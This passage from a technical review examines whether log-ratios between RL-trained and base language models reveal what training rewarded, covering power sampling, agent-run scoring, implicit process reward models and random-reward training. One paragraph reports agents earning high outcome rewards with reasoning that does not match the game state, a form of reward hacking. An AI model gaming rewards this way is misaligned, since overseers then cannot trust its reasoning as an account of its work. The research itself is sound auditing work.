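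Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling on Math-500, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling thus recovered 61% of the gain that low temperature had not. Even if power sampling matched GRPO's accuracy, that would not prove that the two methods had the same output distribution. Karan and Du found that GRPO's responses clustered at the highest base-model likelihoods, while power sampling's were more spread out.

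### The case that correctness matters

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with other models and harder problems. On Math-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO across three pairs of models. The baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably accounts for part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. On AIME problems, power sampling had no consistent advantage over ordinary sampling and didn't meaningfully beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, power sampling scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025. Ordinary sampling scored 10.0% and 9.6%, and the GRPO model scored about 23% on both.

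The low AIME scores may be partly due to the sampler. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that contained no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition. A short run on long responses may not get close to the power distribution, so the scores aren't a reliable test of that distribution.

Zhang and colleagues then tested where the GRPO model's advantage came from. They let the base model write each response but substituted the GRPO model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. Committing to a single token at those positions could itself affect accuracy, so they repeated the test with the base model's own first choices there, after forcing the GRPO model's usual opening word, "Alright". Accuracy reached only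 14.7% in this test.

The result is strong evidence against token-by-token sharpening, because lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely. It is weaker evidence against sharpening over whole responses, which can change the most likely token, as in the example with two openings.

The word "Alright" also shows a limit of the reward reading. Forcing responses to open with it recovered 35% of GRPO's gain, so the word affects performance. But the GRPO model consistently opened with it, whether or not it solved the problem. A large log-ratio on that word would reveal a habit that training had strengthened, without helping an auditor tell a good response from a bad one.

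Mittal and colleagues' training on base log-probability and Shen and colleagues' chess models, both described earlier, also provide evidence against pure sharpening. Overall, the results support a mixed account of ordinary RLVR. Training mostly reweights responses the base model can already produce, and it often makes likely responses more likely, partly because they tend to be correct. But correctness also affects which responses gain probability, so raising the base distribution to a single power describes the whole change poorly.

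### Testing the log-ratio with base probability held fixed

On easy prompts, sharpening and reward predict much the same log-ratios, because the base model's favourite answers are usually correct. The useful question for an auditor is whether the log-ratio predicts correctness among responses with the same base log-probability and length. One way to find out is to collect many responses to each prompt, score them under both models, and fit

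log-ratio = prompt constant + a · log q(y) + c · length + g · correct

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Pure sharpening predicts a = k − 1 and g = 0. Exact mirror descent with a 0-or-1 reward predicts a = 0 and a positive g. A mixture of sharpening and reward makes both positive. Length needs its own term because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, and because overlong penalties and token-level losses can affect long responses separately.

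The earlier policy that combined k = 2 with a reward at β = 1 had log-ratios of −0.19 for W, +0.30 for A and −0.10 for B, which put the correct response B much closer to W than to A. Subtracting log q(y) from each gives 0.50, 1.50 and 1.50. The two correct responses, A and B, are now equal and exactly 1 above W, which is the true difference in reward. For pure sharpening with k = 4, the same method subtracts 3 · log q(y) and leaves all three responses with the same value.

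An auditor can also reverse the regression and predict correctness from the log-ratio, base log-probability and length. With base log-probability included, replacing the log-ratio with the trained model's log-probability gives the same coefficient and predictions, because the log-ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The test therefore measures what the trained model adds to the base model in predicting correctness.

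A collapsed model's responses to any one prompt vary too little, so most of the responses should come from the base model. Each prompt needs both correct and wrong responses. The set should also include prompts where the most common answer is wrong, because the two accounts differ on those.

A positive g would not prove that the verifier rewarded correctness on those prompts, because correct responses might share a format or an opening that training favoured elsewhere. The straight-line correction can also be wrong. Plain gradient ascent gives an extra boost to correct responses that the base model already found likely, but it lowers the probability of wrong ones that the base model found likely. The fit should therefore allow correct and wrong responses to have different slopes. With separate slopes, g is the gap between the two groups at one chosen base log-probability, and an auditor should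 check whether the gap keeps its sign over the range that the responses cover.

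## Scoring agents with released checkpoint pairs

If log-ratios still carry a reward signal in ordinary released models, they should help distinguish an agent's successful runs from its failures. Oh and colleagues tested this on language models that use tools and talk to customers over many turns. They computed the log-ratio, which they call the "progress advantage", from pairs of models that developers had already released, with no further training. It predicts success, but only slightly better than simpler scores do, and for most of the pairs nobody outside the developer knows how the final model was trained.

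### Why a token's log-ratio is an advantage

Under a reference penalty, the log-ratio of a complete response gives its reward up to a constant that depends on the prompt. An agent's run is more complicated because tool results and customer replies, which the agent doesn't control, come between its messages. To handle this, Oh and colleagues work one token at a time.

Let s be everything in the context so far and a the next token. Write V(s) for the best achievable future reward from s, net of future penalties. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for a plus the average of V over whatever the environment might return next. Choosing a distribution for the next token is then the familiar penalised problem with Q in place of the reward, and its optimum is the tilted posterior

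π(a|s) = q(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where q is the reference policy. Substituting this back into the objective gives V(s) = β · log Z(s), so

β · log[π(a|s)/q(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which measures how much better token a is than the optimal policy's average choice at that point, with penalties counted. Recovering the reward from it would also require V before and after the token, which the two models do not provide. When a model writes text with no environment involved, these values cancel as the log-ratios are added up, leaving the total reward minus a constant for the prompt. With a random environment, they do not fully cancel, and the sum also includes a term due to chance in the environment.

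Suppose an agent can call tool X, which works 80% of the time, or tool Y, which works 20% of the time. A successful call earns a reward of 1, the reference policy picks each tool half the time, and β is 1. The optimal policy calls X with probability 0.646, and the log-ratios are +0.26 for X and −0.34 for Y. X gets +0.26 even on runs where the call fails, because calling it was still the better decision. So even exact log-ratios cannot predict outcomes perfectly. In this example, a random success has a higher log-ratio than a random failure 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

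### The model pairs and the score

The main experiments use Gemma4-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo3-7B. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the reference is the pretrained model, so their log-ratios reflect all later training, including any supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward term. Only the Olmo pair isolates reinforcement learning, because its reference is the checkpoint saved after Direct Preference Optimization. Olmo 3's published recipe also omits the KL penalty, so this pair is the most relevant of the four to models trained without one.

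Four of the five benchmarks give agents tasks to complete. BFCLv4 has 200 tasks that require exact sequences of tool calls, WebShop has 100 shopping tasks on a simulated website, and AgentDojo has 97 office, banking and travel tasks. τ²-bench has 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in which the agent serves a simulated customer. The fifth benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the step that caused the failure.

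A run contains thousands of tokens, so the token log-ratios have to be combined into a score for each step and then for the run. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of doing this, such as averaging the log-ratios in each step and then taking the lowest step score. Their headline results use whichever method worked best for each model and benchmark.

### Choosing among eight attempts

In the first set of tests, the agent attempted each task eight times, and one attempt was chosen by its log-ratio. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Gemma4-4B before the slash and Qwen3.5-9B after it. With greedy decoding, the agent made only one attempt at each task.

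| Benchmark | Average of the eight | Greedy decoding | Chosen by log-ratio | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop | 41.6 / 26.4 | 32.0 / 21.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 38.8 / 89.0 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 34.5 / 64.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |
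| Average | 33.1 / 54.7 | 33.4 / 54.6 | 38.8 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

A perfect chooser would have gained 12.3 points over a random pick with Gemma and 12.8 with Qwen. The log-ratio achieved 46% of that gain with Gemma and 58% with Qwen. The best competing score for Gemma came from ThinkPRM-14B, a reward model trained to check reasoning step by step, and averaged 33.6%. The best for Qwen was a measure of the agent's own confidence, which averaged 55.8%.

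Greedy decoding tied with the log-ratio on BFCLv4 and beat it on AgentDojo for both models, with an eighth of the sampling. The log-ratio's advantage over greedy decoding comes entirely from WebShop and Airline, where varied attempts are more useful. Airline has only 50 tasks, so Gemma's improvement there is about seven more tasks solved.

The log-ratio can also score runs from other models. On Who&When, whose runs came from GPT-4o agents, Oh and colleagues predicted that the lowest-scoring step was the error. On the hand-crafted agent systems, this method's accuracy was close to that of AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors.

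### Predicting success

The next test used one greedy run per task on τ²-bench to check whether the score separated successes from failures. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each run and predicted the outcome.

| Domain and scorer | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo3-7B |
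|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, log-ratio | 0.865 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.519 | 0.715 |
| Retail, log-ratio | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.852 | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.656 |

The log-ratio did better than the judge on Airline for three of the four models. On Retail the judge did far better for three of the four. The exception was Olmo, for which the smaller ThinkPRM-7B reached 0.670, slightly above the log-ratio.

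These samples are small. On Airline, the 95% bootstrap intervals are 0.54 to 0.93 for Olmo and 0.44 to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, which solved only six of the 50 tasks. Oh and colleagues do not claim the improvement is statistically significant in general.

Choosing the best of 25 combinations on the test data also inflates the results. Gemma solved 17 of the 50 Airline tasks. With that split, the AUROC of an uninformative score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of 25 unrelated uninformative scores would average about 0.67. For Qwen3-14B, that average would be 0.75, which is above the reported 0.739. The real inflation is smaller because the 25 combinations are all versions of one score and overlap heavily, but it is probably not negligible.

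The fairest comparison selects from the same 25 combinations when scoring with each model's log-probability alone. Averaged over the eight settings, the trained model alone reached 0.679, the reference model alone 0.695 and the log-ratio 0.732. The reference model alone therefore provided most of the predictive power, though in three of the four pairs it had received no post-training. The log-ratio's margin of 0.037 over the reference model is the better estimate of what comparing the two models adds. Even this margin might partly reflect base-model surprisal, which dominates the log-ratio of a low-entropy model's own outputs.

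Oh and colleagues also tried fixing one combination for all the best-of-eight tests and another for all the success predictions. The log-ratio still ranked first of eight methods at choosing attempts, though its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. At predicting success, its average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind Claude at 2.00 and slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. They chose both combinations by their average rank on the same benchmarks, so this is not a fully independent test either.

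The combination that worked best in Airline was the highest token score in each step, averaged over the run, while in Retail it was the lowest token score in the last step. Oh and colleagues suggest that retail tasks often end with one decisive tool call, whereas airline tasks are negotiations that succeed or fail gradually. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

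Successful and failed Airline runs had different scores from the very first steps. An advantage compares an action with the alternatives at the same point, so it should not differ between easy and hard tasks before the agent has done much. The score may reflect differences between tasks as well as the quality of the agent's decisions. With only one run per task, the experiment cannot separate the two.

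### Clipping and the distance from the optimum

The derivation assumes a reference penalty. Oh and colleagues' argument that clipping can replace the penalty does not cover DAPO, because DAPO's clipping limits apply to each round separately. Anyone with a released checkpoint pair can check whether the final model is within such limits relative to the reference. If every token's probability were within 20% of its reference value, every log-ratio would be between about −0.22 and 0.18.

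Even if the limits did hold, the log-ratio would not equal the advantage. In the three-response example, the base probabilities are 0.5 for W, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy with the highest expected reward within limits of 0.8 and 1.2 multiplies W's probability by 0.8 and the other two by 1.2. A and B then have the same log-ratio, +0.18, although B's reward is twice A's. In general, the best policy under such limits multiplies the probability of nearly every response by one of the two limits, so its log-ratios show which responses were above some threshold but not by how much.

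The derivation also needs a policy close to the optimum. Oh and colleagues assume this for public models and concede that the assumption is "barely falsifiable", since developers rarely publish full training details. One of their runs suggests that closeness to the optimum may not matter much in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop using GRPO, with a reward of 10 for success and a KL coefficient of 0.01. With those settings, the optimal policy's odds of success over failure would be e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the reference model's, which no real run would approach. Selecting attempts by the log-ratio from this run still yielded a successful one on 38% of tasks, compared with 35% for the public Qwen2.5 pair and 31% for random choice.

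These good results are weak evidence for the theory, because any training, including supervised fine-tuning on successful examples, would produce a useful score if it raised the probability of good actions more than that of bad ones.

### Sokoban and FrozenLake with a known reference

Oh and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew the true reference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and every move has a predictable result. In FrozenLake, it crosses slippery ice, and the intended move happens only 80% of the time. The trained agent made 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles, and the researchers used the log-ratio, averaged over tokens and then over steps, to pick one attempt per puzzle.

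Oh and colleagues do not state whether these runs used a KL penalty, but they followed StarPO-S, a recipe that *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. StarPO-S removes the KL term, which had a coefficient of 0.001 in its predecessor, plain StarPO. It also uses DAPO's clipping limits and trains only on the quarter of prompts whose rewards vary most. Unless Oh and colleagues changed the default, the log-ratios came from agents trained with no reference penalty.

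On Sokoban, the log-ratio to the true reference gave the highest score to a successful attempt for every puzzle. This is the best evidence in the study that training without a penalty can leave a usable reward signal. But the test was favourable, because the agent was playing the game it had trained on, attempts were compared only with others at the same puzzle, and only the highest-scoring attempt counted. The experiment also did not compare the log-ratio with either model's log-probability alone.

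The choice of reference mattered a lot. When Oh and colleagues used the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B instead of the instruction-tuned model, the log-ratio beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. Most of the released pairs in their main experiments have the same kind of mismatch. Using the average of the pretrained and final models' weights as the reference closed about 60% of the gap. With Qwen3.5-9B on the Airline tasks, however, simple averaging mostly made predictions worse. A merging method designed to resolve conflicts between weight changes usually improved them.

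On FrozenLake, all three references gave similar gains over a random pick but stayed far below a perfect chooser. The derivation predicts this kind of shortfall, because a random slip into a hole does not lower the log-ratio of the move before it.

Log-ratios on an agent's reasoning may be less informative than those on its moves. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that when rewards reflected only the outcome, agents could earn high rewards with reasoning that did not match the state of the game. In their Sokoban runs with a smaller model, average reasoning length fell from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps. In runs that collapsed, agents settled into fixed phrases, which would have high log-ratios whether or not they contributed to success.

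### Log-ratios trained to match outcomes

The log-ratio in a released pair is a by-product of training. Other researchers train a log-ratio deliberately, as a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. Building one usually requires people or repeated simulations to label individual steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids this by defining the reward of a complete solution as a log-ratio and fitting it to correctness:

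score = β · (sum over tokens of log[reward model's probability / reference model's probability])

The sigmoid function turns the score into a predicted probability that the solution is correct, and training adjusts the reward model to match the verifier's labels. With β = 0.05, for example, a solution whose token log-ratios sum to 40 has a score of 2 and a predicted probability of 88%. The sum over the first few steps then scores an unfinished solution. These implicit process reward models beat the baselines at choosing among solutions on MATH, a set of competition problems, and extra training on step labels did not improve them further.

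*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses an implicit reward model during reinforcement learning, in a method called PRIME. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe it, the policy generates a batch of solutions, the verifier labels them, and the same batch updates the reward model. The policy's advantage combines the reward model's token-level scores with the verifier's outcome reward. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME raised average scores on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model.

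PRIME therefore involves two log-ratios. The first is the reward model's, which training forces to match the verifier. The second compares the final policy with its starting point and has no such constraint. An auditor who receives only the policy has only the second log-ratio.

*LaSeR* (2025) trains the policy to score its own answers. It adds a squared-error loss to ordinary RLVR so that the model's log-probability for one chosen token at the end of the response, once rescaled and with a precomputed constant subtracted, predicts the verifier's reward. The trained model can then check its own answers by reading one extra probability. That probability is informative because of the added loss, so LaSeR's high accuracy is not evidence about models trained without that loss.

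### Surface wording and credit for individual steps

Even log-ratios trained as rewards have known weaknesses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares these implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. Both kinds were trained with the same data, loss and starting model. Across six small language models trained on general preference data, the explicit model was more often the more accurate one when responses were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

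This happens because an implicit reward depends on the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "twelve" at some position leaves less for "12", although the two mean the same. Razin and colleagues show that training that raises the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An explicit reward model largely avoids this problem if its internal representations of the two responses are similar. The same constraint on token probabilities applies to any policy, so there is no obvious reason why log-ratios produced by reinforcement learning would be less sensitive to wording.

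They also rule out the explanation that implicit models do badly because they must learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them. An implicit model can separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly, by a margin δ, while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ and β both equal to 1, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts could separate them perfectly and still succeed fewer than three times in a million. In an experiment on finding a route that visits every point of a graph once, an implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but never generated one. A low success rate on a problem is therefore not a reason to dismiss the log-ratios on that problem.

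Locating an error within a solution is harder than ranking whole solutions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that outcome labels constrain only the sum of the log-ratios, so many ways of dividing it among the steps fit equally well. Suppose a correct four-step solution has a total score of 2. One reward model might give each step 0.5, while another gives them 3, −2, 0.5 and 0.5. Both models have the same training loss, but the second scores a correct step as a mistake.

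They tested both abilities on mathematics problems. The ranking scores below are average accuracy after choosing among up to 64 solutions. The error-location scores are F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the step that contains a mistake. Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Starting model | Implicit model, ranking | Q-RM, ranking | Implicit model, error location | Q-RM, error location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
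| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 20.3 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |

The implicit model ranked solutions about as well as Q-RM but was usually worse at finding errors. This gap varied and was small for the largest model. Part of it may come from sensitivity to wording and layout, because ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data.

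The log-ratio formula itself does not cause the problem. Gao and colleagues trained another implicit model to predict the final outcome from every partial solution, using the average log-ratio up to that point. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the error-location score from 25.4 to 39.1 with the same outcome labels. The new model also helped in reinforcement learning. Adding its scores to GRPO raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 16.3%, while adding the ordinary implicit model's scores lowered it to 13.3%.

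Success at choosing whole runs with a released pair does not show that the pair's log-ratios for individual steps are reliable. The theory determines every token's log-ratio at the penalised optimum, but this guarantee does not cover models trained without a penalty.

### Mathematics models trained without a penalty

Oh and colleagues' experiments include no mathematics benchmark. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* and Gao and colleagues do report mathematics results, but for log-ratios fitted to correctness labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) mentions Self-PRM, which found that language models can develop the ability to reward their own work during reinforcement learning. The survey presents this as self-evaluation, not as a comparison with the base model. None of these studies tests whether the log-ratio produced by training with a recipe like DAPO can identify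 correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Olmo 3's reasoning models would suit such a test, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their intermediate checkpoints. Each problem would need both correct and wrong solutions, as in the regression test described earlier. Researchers should also use separate problems to choose how to combine tokens, and compare the log-ratio with each model's log-probability alone.

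## Models trained on random rewards

A log-ratio could pass that test on mathematics problems without reflecting a reward for correct answers. Researchers can check for this by replacing the verifier with a coin flip, so that the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. The model still changes during training, and its accuracy sometimes rises sharply. If its log-ratios also predict correctness, then finding that they do so in a model trained with a real verifier is weak evidence about what that verifier rewarded.

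### The original results

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on the Math-500 benchmark.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
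| Incorrect label | An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gains were smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

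Much of Qwen's improvement came from writing Python code more often, which it already did in most responses. Before training, 65% of its Math-500 responses included Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. The code itself seems to help, because forcing the untrained model to open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

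The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it considerably, so some of the gain may be ability the model already had but didn't show with the original prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related concern about several reinforcement-learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, because their reported accuracies differ from official or standardised scores.

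### Why a coin flip can change a model

Under GRPO, random rewards still produce nonzero advantages. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite rewards are equally likely and would reverse every sign, so the average update for any given set of responses is zero. The model's weights still change during a single run, because the updates add up to a random walk. They change even on problems that the model always solves, where a verifier's rewards would produce no update.

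Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which breaks this symmetry. A fixed clipping limit restricts rare tokens more than likely ones, so random updates could on balance favour whatever the model already tends to do. With clipping, random rewards increased both accuracy and the use of code. When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, neither showed the same increase over 650 steps. However, results from unclipped runs with other seeds rose or fell by chance.

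Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on random rewards and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. The clipping rate never exceeded 0.2%, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That calculation ignores direction. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, while clipping could push the same way every time. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of the random steps would overtake their combined effect after roughly 300 updates.

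*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data contained the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of Math-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that GRPO strengthens the right answer format and that the model then retrieves memorised answers. On newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also explains the gains as retrieval of memorised answers.

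Chen and colleagues dispute this because they saw similar gains in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its Math-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable at around step 150. This does not rule out contamination, since they describe both the Llama base and the teacher model as contaminated on Math-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is better evidence, since it may also be contaminated but did not make similar gains.

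They suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards lose on average c(G − c)/G of the advantage that correct responses should have received. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and it always equals the entire signal that true rewards would have provided. The formula can explain why training is more stable in strong models, but not what would make them improve.

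*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Identical responses and coin flips

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues tested random rewards on checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. They generated arithmetic word problems from templates, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised the answers. Their training runs lasted 500 steps and changed only small matrices added to the frozen model.

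One experiment compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data, including mathematics. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set. In each of 16 repetitions, the two checkpoints received the same responses and coin flips.

| Responses from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
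|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set. Both models were randomly rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so the damage that Chen and colleagues calculate cannot explain the difference. Clipping cannot explain it either, because these runs did not use it.

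Results varied widely between runs. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from the pretraining checkpoint's responses, one of the 16 runs reached 80%, but six ended at 5% or below. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that when both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's responses, the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's.

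The scoring method also affects the results. Models sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the scorer could take a number from the invented one. When the researchers scored only the text before a new question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose responses it learned from. The mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5% and rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. The main score barely reflected the pretraining checkpoint's drop.

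### Random tokens as prompts

Mao and colleagues also varied the training prompts, using an end-of-mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5%. Four of the five kinds of prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the fifth consisted only of random tokens. Every run used random rewards and was tested on real problems.

| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best final accuracy | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
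|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problems with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, training on random tokens took one run to 68.5%, though the average fell below the starting accuracy. Without it, every evaluation stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction clearly made accuracy change more, since 16 of 32 runs moved by more than 10 points with it and none did without. The evidence that it made improvement more likely is weaker (four runs against none, p = 0.125). The random tokens also came from slightly different vocabularies, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

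The added matrices grew to about the same size in both conditions, 2.10 with the instruction and 2.30 without it. Their size is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, but it suggests that large changes to the weights need not change accuracy much. Log-ratios could presumably be large in both conditions.

Gains were often temporary or partly due to answer format. In a wider scan of 12 mid-training checkpoints, 35 of 96 random-reward runs reached 50% accuracy at some point, but only 15 ended at or above 50%. All 15 fell below 50% when the scorer required the requested answer format.

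### Predicting correctness without a reward for it

Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are coin flips and no other training decision depends on the verifier, replacing the verifier does not change the distribution of training runs. The final log-ratios would have the same distribution even if the verifier had counted wrong answers as correct. Any correlation between these log-ratios and correctness must therefore come from the starting model, the prompts, the training algorithm or chance.

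We can estimate how large the correlation could be from Qwen's habit of writing code. Suppose random-reward training only raises the share of responses with code from 65% to 95.6%, leaving relative probabilities unchanged among responses with code and among those without. Every response with code then has a log-ratio of log(0.956/0.65), or +0.39, and every other response has log(0.044/0.35), or −2.07. Code appears in 80% of the base model's correct responses and 50% of its wrong ones, so the log-ratio's AUROC for correctness is 0.65, although the reward never depended on correctness. Oh and colleagues' log-ratios reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.72 on retail tasks, and 0.65 is a more demanding baseline for those results than 0.5. The tasks are very different, though, and the 0.65 is calculated across all the problems together, so it may partly reflect differences in their difficulty.

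Controlling for base-model probability and length might not remove this correlation. In the example, the log-ratio depends only on whether a response contains code. Among equally probable responses of the same length, those with code could still be correct more often, and correctness would then have a positive coefficient in the regression. Adding a variable for code would reduce that coefficient to zero, but an auditor would first have to know that code was the relevant habit.

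In the incorrect-label run, the model trained only on problems where its majority answer was wrong, and only responses with that wrong answer earned a reward. Accuracy on Math-500 still rose by 24.1 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right answers, and that the reward also encouraged answers in a format the verifier could read. Log-ratios on new problems could therefore favour correct answers even though the verifier penalised them during training.

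A developer can also introduce information about correctness after training, by choosing which run to release. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing the most accurate of eight random-reward runs conveys at most three bits about the verifier. That can be enough to pick a run with 80% accuracy over one with 2%. The released model's log-ratios might then predict correctness because of this selection.

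Conversely, training may have rewarded correctness even if the log-ratios don't predict it. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for 50 steps, then assigned rewards by coin flip for the next 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% accuracy early on, then fell to 1.0% and 3.0%.

### Confidence and majority vote

Some methods reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. These rewards fall between random rewards and a verifier's rewards, because they are computed without the correct answers but still correlate with correctness when the model is usually right.

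In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks. The self-certainty method rewards confidence, and the entropy method rewards less random outputs.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Correct answer | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
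| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Low entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |

Rewards based on the model's own outputs worked almost as well as true rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, but the two confidence-based rewards improved Llama little or not at all. Runs with these rewards often improved early and then collapsed, and the table gives the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed. Ye and colleagues found that a collapsing model eventually gave the same final answer to every problem, first within a batch and then across batches. They stabilised training by using answer frequency as the reward and preventing updates to the answer tokens.

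When the reward is majority vote, the log-ratio can accurately reflect the reward and still mislead an auditor about correctness. Suppose the labels are fixed before training and the majority answer is right on 70% of problems. Under ideal mirror descent, the log-ratio separates correct from wrong responses perfectly on those problems. On the other 30%, suppose half of the wrong responses give the majority answer. A correct response scores below those and ties with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.25. The average over all problems is 0.775, which an auditor could easily mistake for the result of a noisy correctness reward. The auditor can distinguish the two rewards on the problems where the majority is wrong, because training with a true verifier would make the correct answer more likely there.

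Confidence rewards are closer to pure sharpening, which also favours common wrong answers, so the same problems would expose them.

### A twin-run control

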